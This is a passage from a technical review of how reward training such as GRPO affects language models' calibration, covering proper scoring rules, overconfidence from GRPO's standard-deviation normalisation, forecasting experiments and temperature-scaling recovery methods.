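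Ma and colleagues address this by training answers and confidence on separate tokens. The reasoning and answer tokens receive an advantage based only on correctness, while the confidence tokens receive one based only on how close the stated confidence is to a target. The target is the average of the share of correct responses in the group and the response's own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong.

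The reward for confidence is minus the absolute distance to this target. Tan and colleagues point out that this is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose 60% of the responses in a group are right and the model can't tell which. The target is 0.8 for right responses and 0.3 for wrong ones, so the model would earn the highest average reward by always stating 80%, which is overconfident by 20 points.

The method nevertheless worked well in their experiments on Qwen3-8B, where ECE averaged 0.128 across five sets of mathematics problems, compared with 0.372 for the stated confidence of a model trained on correctness alone. The next table compares accuracy across the experiments relevant to the dispute. The figures for Tan and colleagues are unweighted averages over their three difficulty levels.

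| Experiment | Correctness only | Squared-error reward | Separate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Binary Rewards*, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | – |
| *Beyond Binary Rewards*, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | – |
| Tan and colleagues, BigMath | 67.7% | 67.1% | – |
| Tan and colleagues, DeepMath | 44.8% | 42.9% | – |
| Tan and colleagues, modified HotpotQA | 42.1% | 41.8% | – |
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | 57.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |

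When both models are asked for their confidence, the one trained with the squared-error reward is about one point less accurate than the one trained only on correctness, as in most of the other experiments. Ma and colleagues usually report a gap of about four points because they use the correctness-only model's accuracy when it isn't asked for its confidence, which is 60.4%. Asking for it lowers that model's accuracy to 57.4%.

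Their stronger evidence comes from comparing two methods that both asked for confidence during training. Accuracy was 60.8% with separate tokens and 56.5% with the squared-error reward. When they removed the separation from their own method and changed nothing else, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. The gap between the two methods was largest on AIME24, where accuracy was 41.6% with separate tokens and 32.8% with the squared-error reward. On the easier MATH-500, both reached 90.2%. This fits the idea that the squared-error reward weakens the incentive on hard questions, but AIME24 has only 30 problems, so its results are noisy.

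A later comparison did not reproduce the advantage. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained the same model on the same collection of mathematics problems, but with a different training set-up. Average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks was 64.2% with correctness alone, 65.3% with the squared-error reward and 64.7% with separate tokens. When they repeated the last two methods with three random seeds, accuracy averaged 65.5% with the squared-error reward and 64.7% with separate tokens. Calibration was also similar, with ECE of 0.145 for the squared-error reward and 0.122 for separate tokens.

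Together, the experiments don't show that accuracy and calibration must conflict. With the squared-error reward, the loss in accuracy is usually between zero and two points. Separating the tokens helps in only some set-ups.

### Confidence values that training never tries

Even a sound reward can only reinforce outputs that the model produces. Before any further training, Wang and colleagues asked three open models how confident they were in their answers to mathematics problems. All three mostly gave a few high values, whether their answers were right or wrong, and fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%.

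This slows learning because the gradient for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it. If π is the probability of stating a particular value, u is that value's average reward and J is the average reward over all values, the gradient for that value's score is

π(u − J).

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 90% confidence in 98 out of 100 responses and 30% in the other two. Stating 30% gets an average reward 0.36 higher, but the gradient towards it is only 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.36 = 0.007. If the model used the two values equally often, the gradient would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.09, about 13 times as large. Only 15% of groups of eight responses would include one that states 30%. In the other 85%, every response states 90%, so training has no other value to compare it with.

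Wang and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B with the squared-error reward. ECE fell during training, but the model still reported only a few confidence values. On the mathematics benchmarks, its three most frequent values made up 68% of its reports on average. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. As a result, the model was underconfident on MATH-500 and overconfident by 23 points on MinervaMath.

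To fix this, they add a stage of SFT before the reward training. They sample responses from the model, replace each stated confidence with a target based on how often the model solves the problem and whether that response was right, and balance the data so that each confidence level appears about equally often. The model learns to state low confidence on its wrong responses without imitating the reasoning in them. The table shows the results after training with the same squared-error reward from each starting point.

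| Starting point | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics ECE | Other accuracy | Other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.3% | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.312 |
| After the SFT stage | 67.2% | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.182 |

The same stage lowered average ECE for all five confidence-training methods tested. The reward was the same in both rows, so part of the overconfidence left after reward training comes from the model's earlier habits. ECE was 0.18 on other tasks, so broader habits don't solve the whole problem.

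### What happens to answer probability

A model's stated confidence can be calibrated even when its answer probability is not. The best policy under the squared-error reward always answers A and states 60% confidence, so its answer probability is 100%. A researcher would find this model calibrated when measuring its stated confidence, but overconfident by 40 points when measuring its answer probability or sample agreement.

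Actual training may not go that far. *Beyond Binary Rewards* measured answer-token probabilities only for the model rewarded for correctness alone, and their average exceeded its accuracy on HotpotQA by about 36 points. The evidence for the squared-error reward is only indirect. Wang and colleagues took a majority vote among several of their model's responses to each question, which raised its accuracy on mathematics from 65.3% to 70.9%. Voting can help only if responses differ, so the model had not collapsed onto one answer per question, but this doesn't show whether its answer probabilities were calibrated.

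Rewarding a list of answers is one way to preserve the missing information. Tan and colleagues cite a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill that considers this setting, with a fixed bonus when the right answer is on the list. Suppose the bonus is 1 and the reward falls by the squared error of each stated probability. Each different answer then adds the square of its true probability to the average reward. In the three-answer example, listing A alone earns 0.36, listing A and B earns 0.45, and listing all three earns 0.46. The best policy still produces the same text every time, "A 60%, B 30%, C 10%", but that text now contains the whole distribution.

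Training on one answer at a time only partly produces this consistency. *Beyond Binary Rewards* sampled several responses to each question and added up the confidence the model stated for each different answer. The total should not exceed 100%, because only one answer can be right. After training with the squared-error reward, the totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA. On other datasets they were often higher, though closer to 100% than after correctness-only training.

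A reward can also act on sample agreement directly. Suppose each response earns 1 if it is right, minus the share of the other samples that give the same answer. When a policy gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, these answers earn on average

0.6 − a, 0.3 − b and 0.1 − c.

If the policy gives A 90% of the time, A receives an average reward of −0.3, while B and C receive more, so training moves probability away from A. The rewards are equal only when the policy gives A, B and C their calibrated probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The penalty for agreement makes the objective quadratic in the policy's probabilities, as in a Brier score for the whole distribution. Rewarding agreement without checking the answers would instead move probability toward the most common answer, because that answer would always receive the highest reward.

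Answers that mean the same thing must count as one, or the model could avoid the penalty by varying its wording. The reward also has a drawback that calibrated stated confidence avoids. A single sample from the calibrated policy is right 14 percentage points less often than answer A, so a developer has to draw many samples and use the most common answer to recover the difference.

Methods that use token probabilities instead of sampled answers have had modest results so far. Ma and colleagues tested one that adjusts GRPO's objective according to the probability of each response. Its ECE on the five mathematics sets was 0.23, compared with 0.26 for ordinary GRPO's token probabilities. Its AUROC was higher than ordinary GRPO's (0.82 compared with 0.75), but its accuracy was lower (57.6% compared with 60.4%).

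## How the training algorithm can distort a sound reward

Standard GRPO divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This keeps updates similar in size across prompts, but it can also make a model overconfident when the reward is a proper scoring rule.

Bereket and Leskovec showed that the training algorithm can distort a sound reward. They trained models to predict chance events. The models stated a probability for each event, and their reward was the logarithmic score.

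Chance events are a cleaner test of overconfidence than mathematics. In mathematics, a model can learn to be right every time, which would justify full confidence. But if an event has a 70% chance given all the information available to the model, a forecast of 100% is overconfident.

### Two prediction tasks

The first task used 10,000 artificial yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own random chance of a "yes". The "language model" was only a set of adjustable scores for choosing a probability between 1% and 99% in each category. In the second task, Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a gene with CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. It was tested on genes whose suppression it had not seen in training.

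The researchers compared four algorithms. PPO subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward, and RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group. Neither divides by the standard deviation.

| Algorithm | Synthetic ECE | Synthetic AUROC | Gene ECE | Gene AUROC | Gene accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
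| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Accuracy here is the share of correct answers when a forecast above 50% counts as a "yes". It was 75% for all four algorithms on the synthetic task and almost equal across algorithms on the gene task, so differences in accuracy can't explain the differences in calibration.

On the synthetic task, standard GRPO trained the model to state 99% for every category with a true chance above 50% and 1% for every category below 50%. If the true chances are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the events it rates at 99% happen 75% of the time, which produces an ECE of 0.24.

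Bereket and Leskovec ruled out another possible cause, the limit that PPO and GRPO place on how far one update can change a probability. Tightening this limit from 20% to 0.1% left every algorithm's ECE on the synthetic task unchanged to three decimal places.

GRPO's overconfident policy did not maximise the reward. For an event with a 70% chance, stating 99% earns −1.39 on average, while stating 70% earns −0.61. If the true chances are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, always stating 1% or 99%, whichever is closer to the true chance, earns about −1.16 on average, which is less than the −0.69 from always stating 50%. On the gene task, the validation reward began to fall early in the GRPO run. The researchers kept a late version of the model to see where its forecasts would settle, so a developer who stopped training at the best validation reward would probably have seen a lower ECE than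 the reported 0.292.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that maximising reward as such causes overconfidence. Of the four algorithms, only the one that departed from the reward produced miscalibrated forecasts. But the reward in these experiments depended on the stated probability. A reward that depends only on correctness still favours answer probabilities that are too high, even without the division.

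### Why the division favours overconfidence

All the forecasts in a group are about the same event, so they share one outcome. Suppose the event has a 70% chance of happening and the group contains two forecasts, 70% and 90%.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for stating 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| Reward for stating 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
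| Advantage of 90%, without the division | +0.13 | −0.55 | −0.08 |
| Advantage of 90%, with the division | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

If the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, the 90% forecast gains a little when the event happens and loses much more when it doesn't. Its average advantage is negative, so training makes the model less likely to give that forecast. The standard deviation of two rewards is half the difference between them, so dividing by it turns the small gain into +1 and the large loss into −1. Because the event happens more often than not, the average advantage becomes positive and training makes the 90% forecast more likely.

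Larger groups behave in much the same way once their forecasts are close together. Near a forecast c, the logarithmic reward changes at a rate of 1/c if the event happens and −1/(1 − c) if it doesn't. The spread of rewards in the group is proportional to the same rates, so the division cancels them. If the true chance is p and a forecast lies z standard deviations above the group's average, its average advantage is about

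pz − (1 − p)z = (2p − 1)z.

This is positive for every above-average forecast when p is greater than 0.5, so forecasts keep rising towards 100%. When p is below 0.5, they keep falling towards 0%. The linear score creates the same incentive, so the division has in effect replaced a proper score with an improper one.

Switching to the Brier score doesn't help. Its rates of change are 2(1 − c) and −2c, and the division cancels those too. Bereket and Leskovec found the same bias with a Brier reward when they simulated the advantages, though they trained models only with the logarithmic reward.

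The bias also shows in the forecast that the updates favour at each moment. Let σ₁ be the spread of the group's rewards if the event happens and σ₀ the spread if it doesn't. Dividing by the spread gives the two outcomes weights of p/σ₁ and (1 − p)/σ₀ instead of p and 1 − p. If p is 0.7 and σ₀ is twice σ₁, the weights are in the ratio 0.7 to 0.15, and the updates favour a forecast of 0.7/0.85, or about 82%.

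For forecasts close to c, the ratio σ₀/σ₁ is about c/(1 − c). The table shows the result for an event with a 70% chance.

| Current forecasts | σ₀/σ₁ | Forecast that the updates favour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 70% |
| 67% | 2 | 82% |
| 80% | 4 | 90% |
| 90% | 9 | 95% |
| 95% | 19 | 98% |

The favoured forecast is always higher than the current one, so the process has no stopping point short of certainty. It requires the forecasts to be clustered on one side of 50%. When a policy spreads its forecasts evenly from 1% to 99%, the two spreads are equal by symmetry. In the simulations, GRPO's advantages were then close to the true ones. The bias appeared once the forecasts clustered around the true probability, and it grew as they moved past that probability.

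### Several possible outcomes

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend the analysis to questions with any number of outcomes. If outcome k has probability q(k), and σ_k is the spread of rewards across the policy's forecasts when k occurs, standard GRPO favours the forecast proportional to

q(k)/(σ_k + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The formula holds for very large groups whose members all have the same evidence. The favoured forecast equals q only when all the spreads are equal, or approximately when ε is much larger than the spreads.

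Subtracting the group's average reward doesn't cause this distortion, because it leaves the direction of the expected update unchanged. In a group of G responses, it multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G, which makes it 25% smaller when there are four responses.

With more than two outcomes, the division doesn't always produce overconfidence. The next table shows the formula's results for outcomes A, B and C, which have true probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, when ε is negligible.

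| Spreads for A, B and C | Favoured forecast | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 60%, 30%, 10% | None |
| 1, 2, 3 | 77%, 19%, 4% | Sharper |
| 3, 2, 1 | 44%, 33%, 22% | Flatter |
| 3, 1, 3 | 38%, 56%, 6% | B overtakes A |

Ye and colleagues prove that the forecast never becomes less sharp when more probable outcomes have smaller spreads. With two outcomes, the likelier one usually does have the smaller spread, because a group that leans towards it has a smaller spread when it occurs.

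A flatter result has also appeared in practice, though not in forecasting. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies a reward with a diversity bonus, which should leave two answers with some probability each. With groups of four, theory predicts that one answer's probability will settle at 0.875 without the division and at 0.686 with it. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the division reached 0.695.

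The division matters less when chance doesn't affect the reward. The correct answer to a mathematics problem is the same every time the problem appears, so the division rescales all the advantages in a group, which changes how much each problem counts in training but not how its responses rank. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that the division had little effect with sparse, noise-free rewards, but that removing it improved results with the noisy scores of a learned reward model. Developers who tested GRPO only on mathematics could therefore easily have missed the problem.

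### Forecasting real events

Ye and colleagues tested their analysis on GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model. The model searched an archive of dated news articles and then gave a probability for each possible outcome of events listed on the prediction market Polymarket. They trained it with and without the division, using a Brier reward in one pair of runs and a logarithmic reward in the other. The test covered 230 later events, with 3,188 forecasts per run. The Brier score here sums the squared errors over all outcomes, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

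| Training reward | Brier score with the division | Brier score without it | Invalid forecasts with the division | Invalid forecasts without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 | 3 |
| Logarithmic | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 | 13 |

The division made the score worse by about 0.09 under both the logarithmic and the Brier reward. Under the Brier reward, roughly half of that gap came from invalid forecasts, which receive the worst possible score of 2. Without invalid forecasts, the gap is about 0.04 under the Brier reward and still about 0.09 under the logarithmic reward.

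When the researchers compared only questions that both models answered validly, accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.10 and 0.11), but the models trained with the division were more confident and worse calibrated. The theory predicts this pattern for sharpening. The untrained model scored 0.731 in the paper's main results. If the two sets of scores are comparable, training on a proper score with the division made the forecasts worse.

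Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had earlier found the same problem in a smaller model. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, they trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 10,000 Polymarket questions with a Brier reward. After standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0% or 100%. The share was 7.9% when they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

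Extreme forecasts are justified if the events are near-certain, but the model's reasoning suggests that many of these were overconfident. In one case it wrote, "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1". The version without the division sometimes switched between English and Chinese or produced broken sentences. The researchers then penalised such text and added about 100,000 computer-generated questions. The next table shows results on 1,265 later questions.

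| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.089 | 0.215 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.054 | 0.192 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.062 | 0.190 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.093 | 0.202 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.043 | 0.151 |

ReMax is another algorithm that subtracts a baseline and doesn't divide. Training with either algorithm improved calibration, and the trained models were better calibrated than o1, which is probably much larger.

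*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) cites this work as evidence that training on outcomes in general risks pushing forecasts towards 0% or 100% after enough passes through the data, but the experiment links the drift to the division. Repeated passes also risk the model memorising the outcomes, which Turtel and colleagues avoided by showing each question only once. Repetition does not always ruin calibration, since the gene models trained without the division went through their training data about 15 times and still had an ECE of 0.04 or less on new genes.

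Later work has mostly dropped the division. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on about 7,000 questions about news events. They also left out the KL penalty. They ran the same training with each of five strictly proper scoring rules and tested the resulting models on 965 further questions.

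| Reward | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.110 | 0.186 |
| Logarithmic | 0.043 | 0.165 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.045 | 0.168 |
| Spherical | 0.054 | 0.168 |
| Brier | 0.057 | 0.165 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.095 | 0.173 |

Training on the reward alone improved calibration for all five rewards. The small differences between rewards may be chance, since three runs with the logarithmic reward gave ECE values from 0.031 to 0.063. The weak result for Beta(8,8) probably reflects the rule itself rather than chance, because the rule puts nearly all its weight on forecasts near 50%. The penalty for a small error near 90% is less than a thousandth of the penalty for the same error near 50%, so training does little to correct it.

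The choice of scoring rule also affects stability. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes training the same model on about 10,000 questions without the division. Training was more stable with the Brier score than with the logarithmic score, possibly because the logarithmic score can produce very large penalties. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8 on a scale where always stating 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100.

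Removing the division is not enough if the reward ignores confidence. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B without the division on about 50,000 forecasting questions with short written answers. They scored the results with the correctness-minus-squared-error formula from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which also left out the division. After training on correctness alone, the model's average score was negative, lower than the zero it would have scored by stating 0% confidence every time. Adding the squared-error score to the correctness reward, with the algorithm unchanged, gave much better calibration and higher accuracy.

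## Whether lost calibration can be recovered

A developer can't always retrain an overconfident model with a better reward. Correcting the model's confidence scores without retraining can work if reward training only exaggerated the differences in confidence between likely and unlikely answers, because the correction can reverse that change. If training instead pushed every answer to the same extreme confidence, the scores no longer show which answers are doubtful, and no correction to them can recover that information.

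AUROC helps to tell these cases apart because it depends only on the order of the confidences. A strictly increasing change preserves that order, so AUROC stays the same and a developer can undo the change. A change that maps different confidences to the same value creates ties, which destroys the order among them.

Suppose a model answers equal numbers of three kinds of yes-or-no question, with a 60% chance of being right on the first kind, 75% on the second and 90% on the third. The table shows its confidence in those answers after different changes.

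| Version | 60% questions | 75% questions | 90% questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated model | 60% | 75% | 90% | 0.68 |
| Sharpened at temperature 0.4 | 73% | 94% | 99.6% | 0.68 |
| Best policy for a correctness-only reward, β = 0.1 | 92% | 99.8% | 99.996% | 0.68 |
| Best policy for the same reward, no KL penalty | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |

With the KL penalty and a calibrated reference model, the best policy's log-odds for an answer with chance p are log(p/(1 − p)) + (2p − 1)/β, which always increase with p. The penalty therefore preserves the order of answers by chance, even when it does little to prevent overconfidence. The differences can still become too small to use. If the model states whole percentages, 99.8% and 99.996% both round to 100%.

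### Temperature scaling

The most common correction is temperature scaling. A network computes a score, called a logit, for each option before turning the scores into probabilities, and temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so they sum to 1. A T above 1 flattens the distribution without changing which answer is most probable, so accuracy stays the same. Developers usually choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on a set of questions with known answers.

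In the three-answer example, the calibrated probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. Sharpening them at a temperature of 0.4 raises each to the power 2.5, which gives 0.279, 0.049 and 0.003, or 84%, 15% and 1% after rescaling. A developer can undo this by applying a temperature of 2.5, which raises the sharpened probabilities to the power 0.4. This gives 0.933, 0.467 and 0.156, and dividing each by their sum restores 60%, 30% and 10% exactly.

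Reward training rarely has exactly the same effect as a change of temperature. With a correctness-only reward and β = 0.1, the best policy in this example gives the three answers probabilities of 97.5%, 2.4% and 0.1%. The best single temperature, about 4.2, turns these into 62%, 26% and 12%, which are close to the original probabilities but don't match them. RLHF can also distort some tokens more than others, so *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that predicts a separate temperature for each token.

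With more than two options, sharpening can change which questions a model is most confident about, even though sharpening is reversible. Suppose a model gives the options 50%, 49% and 1% on one question and 45%, 27.5% and 27.5% on another. At a temperature of 0.5, its highest probabilities become 51% and 57%, so it is now more confident on the second question. A lower AUROC on multiple-choice questions therefore suggests that information has been lost but does not prove it.

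A low ECE after correction is even weaker evidence, because a correction can achieve it by moving every confidence close to the model's average accuracy. This is a concern for *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses ECE after temperature scaling to separate models that are inherently uncalibrated from those that need only a simple adjustment. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that corrections fitted to labelled data gave nearly every confidence measure a low ECE, including measures that had been higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The remaining differences were in AUROC.

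### From RLHF to reasoning models

Kadavath and colleagues provided the best-known early evidence that calibration can survive reward training. They found that adjusting an RLHF model's temperature to T = 2.5 largely fixed its calibration on three different evaluations. Because they used the same setting for all three, the result is less likely to come from fitting each test separately. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways a temperature adjustment could not repair.

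In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested temperature scaling on models that reason before answering. They trained four models of 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. They trained one version of each model for correctness with GRPO, and another by applying the Brier score directly to the model's answer probabilities after each piece of reasoning. They then fitted a temperature to every version on 300 labelled questions.

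Before scaling, the GRPO models gave at least 99% confidence to 61% to 69% of their wrong answers. The models trained on the Brier score did so for about 1% or less. Scaling lowered the GRPO models' confidence but left their ranking of answers largely unchanged. The researchers looked for a threshold above which they could be statistically confident that no more than 20% of answers were wrong. They found such a threshold in 10 of the 12 runs with the Brier score and in none of the 12 GRPO runs.

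This comparison doesn't show that GRPO destroyed a good ranking, because the models may not have had one before training. A further experiment gives better evidence about the reward. The researchers removed the squared term that makes the Brier score proper, which left a linear score, like a correctness reward. The ranking became worse in three of the four combinations of model and task, while accuracy did not differ significantly. But GRPO and the Brier score gave similar rankings when a 1.7-billion-parameter model judged proposed answers to school mathematics problems.

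### Fine-tuning on labelled questions

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, recalibrated four models that had been trained on human preferences, three with DPO and one with RLHF. Their method, calibration-aware fine-tuning, uses cross-entropy to train the model to give the correct letter on multiple-choice questions. It needs labelled data, and they used 3,000 questions from three datasets on general knowledge, medicine and science. They tested the models on other questions from those datasets and on ARC-Challenge, a science dataset not used in training. The table gives ECE first for the three datasets used in training, then for ARC-Challenge.

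| Model | Before | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.038 / 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 |

On the familiar datasets, temperature scaling with a single temperature removed more than half of the average calibration error, and fine-tuning removed about three quarters. Both methods also helped on ARC-Challenge, although temperature scaling did little there for OLMo 2. All these questions are multiple-choice, so the results don't show whether either method works on free-form answers.

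The success of fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model had kept its old knowledge of its uncertainty, because labelled answers can teach it something new. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge also rose by 2 to 9 points, and higher accuracy by itself lowers ECE when a model is overconfident. The same caution applies to the higher AUROC that Xie, Liu and Yao obtained with SFT after reward training.

Xiao and colleagues also argue that perfect calibration becomes impossible above a certain accuracy. But a system that always reports its average accuracy as its confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0 however accurate it is, so any such limit must come from the model or the training method.

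### Borrowing confidence from the base model

In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) fit a temperature without labels. They choose the temperature that brings a post-trained model's probabilities closest to a base model's, using only questions on which both models choose the same answer.

Questions on which the models disagree would push the temperature T too high. Suppose the post-trained model chooses B from four options, but the base model gives B only 20%. The post-trained model gives B more than 25% at any finite T, so the closest match to 20% is at infinite T, where all four options are equally likely. But B may still be the right answer, because post-training often improves accuracy.

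The method reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of Gemma 3 12B on MMLU from 0.237 to 0.086, compared with 0.097 for temperature scaling with a small set of labels. The base model can come from a different family than the model being calibrated. With Gemma's base model, the method lowered GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions from 0.212 to 0.070.

They also corrected public versions of Llama 3.1 8B from successive stages of post-training, again on medical questions.

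| Training so far | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.251 | 0.054 | 0.282 | 0.212 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 0.252 | 0.060 | 0.282 | 0.212 |

DPO made calibration much worse, but RLVR then added almost nothing to the error. After correction, the three versions of the model had nearly the same Brier score, which depends on ranking as well as calibration. DPO and RLVR had therefore mostly rescaled this model's answer probabilities without erasing the information in them, unless a rise in accuracy hid a loss of that information.

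The researchers fitted each temperature on the kind of question they tested, so these results don't show that a temperature fitted on one kind works on others. However, a developer can easily fit a new one because this requires only unlabelled questions. With self-evaluation probability, the method also worked on open questions, lowering the ECE of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on TruthfulQA from 0.310 to 0.052. The method depends on the base model being calibrated on the questions being asked. Where the base model is underconfident, as Nakkiran and colleagues found for step-by-step school mathematics, the correction would make the later model underconfident too.

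### Confidence that the text leaves out

A model's stated confidence can hide information that its probabilities still contain. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of writing "0.9" and a 30% chance of writing "0.6". A single response shows only one of those numbers, but the average weighted by their probabilities is 0.81. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculated such averages from the probabilities of the digits a model might write, a method that needs no labels or retraining. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B.

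| Version and task | AUROC, written number | AUROC, average over digits | ECE, written number | ECE, average over digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO, mathematics | 0.644 | 0.765 | 0.472 | 0.442 |
| After GRPO, mathematics | 0.775 | 0.864 | 0.199 | 0.192 |
| Before GRPO, programming | 0.690 | 0.782 | 0.418 | 0.389 |
| After GRPO, programming | 0.753 | 0.833 | 0.182 | 0.155 |

The averages ranked answers better in every case, but ECE improved only slightly. Part of the apparent loss of information in stated confidence therefore comes from writing down a single number. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* reports a similar gap in models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The trained models' own activations contained a signal of uncertainty that their confidence did not reflect.

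Fan and colleagues also trained a new confidence measure, CREDO, which they read from the model's output probabilities. They reserve one token for high confidence and one for low confidence, and CREDO is the "high" token's share of their combined probability. Like RLVR, the training requires a way to check answers. The measure worked fairly well on a new kind of task. After training on programming, its ECE on mathematics was 0.117, compared with 0.335 for the stated confidence of a model trained with ordinary GRPO.

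Gao and colleagues had less success when they adapted CREDO to smaller models without tuning it. In four of six runs on judging mathematics answers, every test answer received a confidence above 99.995%. Reading confidence from a probability instead of from text doesn't help if training has pushed that probability to the same extreme for every answer.

An older method adds a separate output to the network. Kadavath and colleagues trained one to predict whether a pretrained model would answer a question correctly, using labels from 30 sampled answers per trivia question. Its AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.69 on Python problems and 0.62 on school mathematics, and it was often poorly calibrated on new tasks. Its AUROC on school mathematics rose to 0.75 after it was trained on three more kinds of task, although the training data still contained no mathematics word problems.

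### Signs of real loss

A falling AUROC is the main warning sign that lost calibration may not be recoverable. For example, standard GRPO produced extreme forecasts of chance events, which had a lower AUROC than the intermediate forecasts from other algorithms. On the same collection of mathematics problems, the AUROC of Qwen3-8B's stated confidence fell in Ma and colleagues' GRPO run but rose in Fan and colleagues' run.

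AUROC can also fall because training changes which answers are wrong. If a model learns to solve the problems it already doubted, its remaining errors are the ones it was confident about. A cleaner test, which none of these experiments includes, would fit the same kind of internal readout to one model before and after reward training and score both readouts on a fixed set of answers.

The other sign is confidence scores so close together that thresholds no longer separate cases. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, applied temperature scaling to the stated confidence of a model trained on correctness alone. On medical questions, the best temperature was about 48. By their formula, a stated 90% becomes 51% and a stated 99% becomes 52%. This removes the overconfidence, but it leaves almost no difference in confidence between answers and does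 not change their order.

The same weakness appeared in a model trained on mathematics and tested on programming. Its accuracy was 57.2% on both the most confident tenth and the most confident quarter of its answers, so raising the confidence threshold did not improve accuracy. A model trained with a reward for ranking right answers above wrong ones reached 77.4% on the top tenth and 72.1% on the top quarter.

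Fan and colleagues counted how many different confidence thresholds a developer could use. Stated confidence after GRPO allowed 21 on mathematics and 17 on programming, compared with 372 and 932 for CREDO. Even training for calibrated stated confidence didn't stop many answers from sharing the same value. With Ma and colleagues' method, which trains answers and confidence on separate tokens, half of the programming answers shared the highest stated value, so no threshold could select a smaller group.
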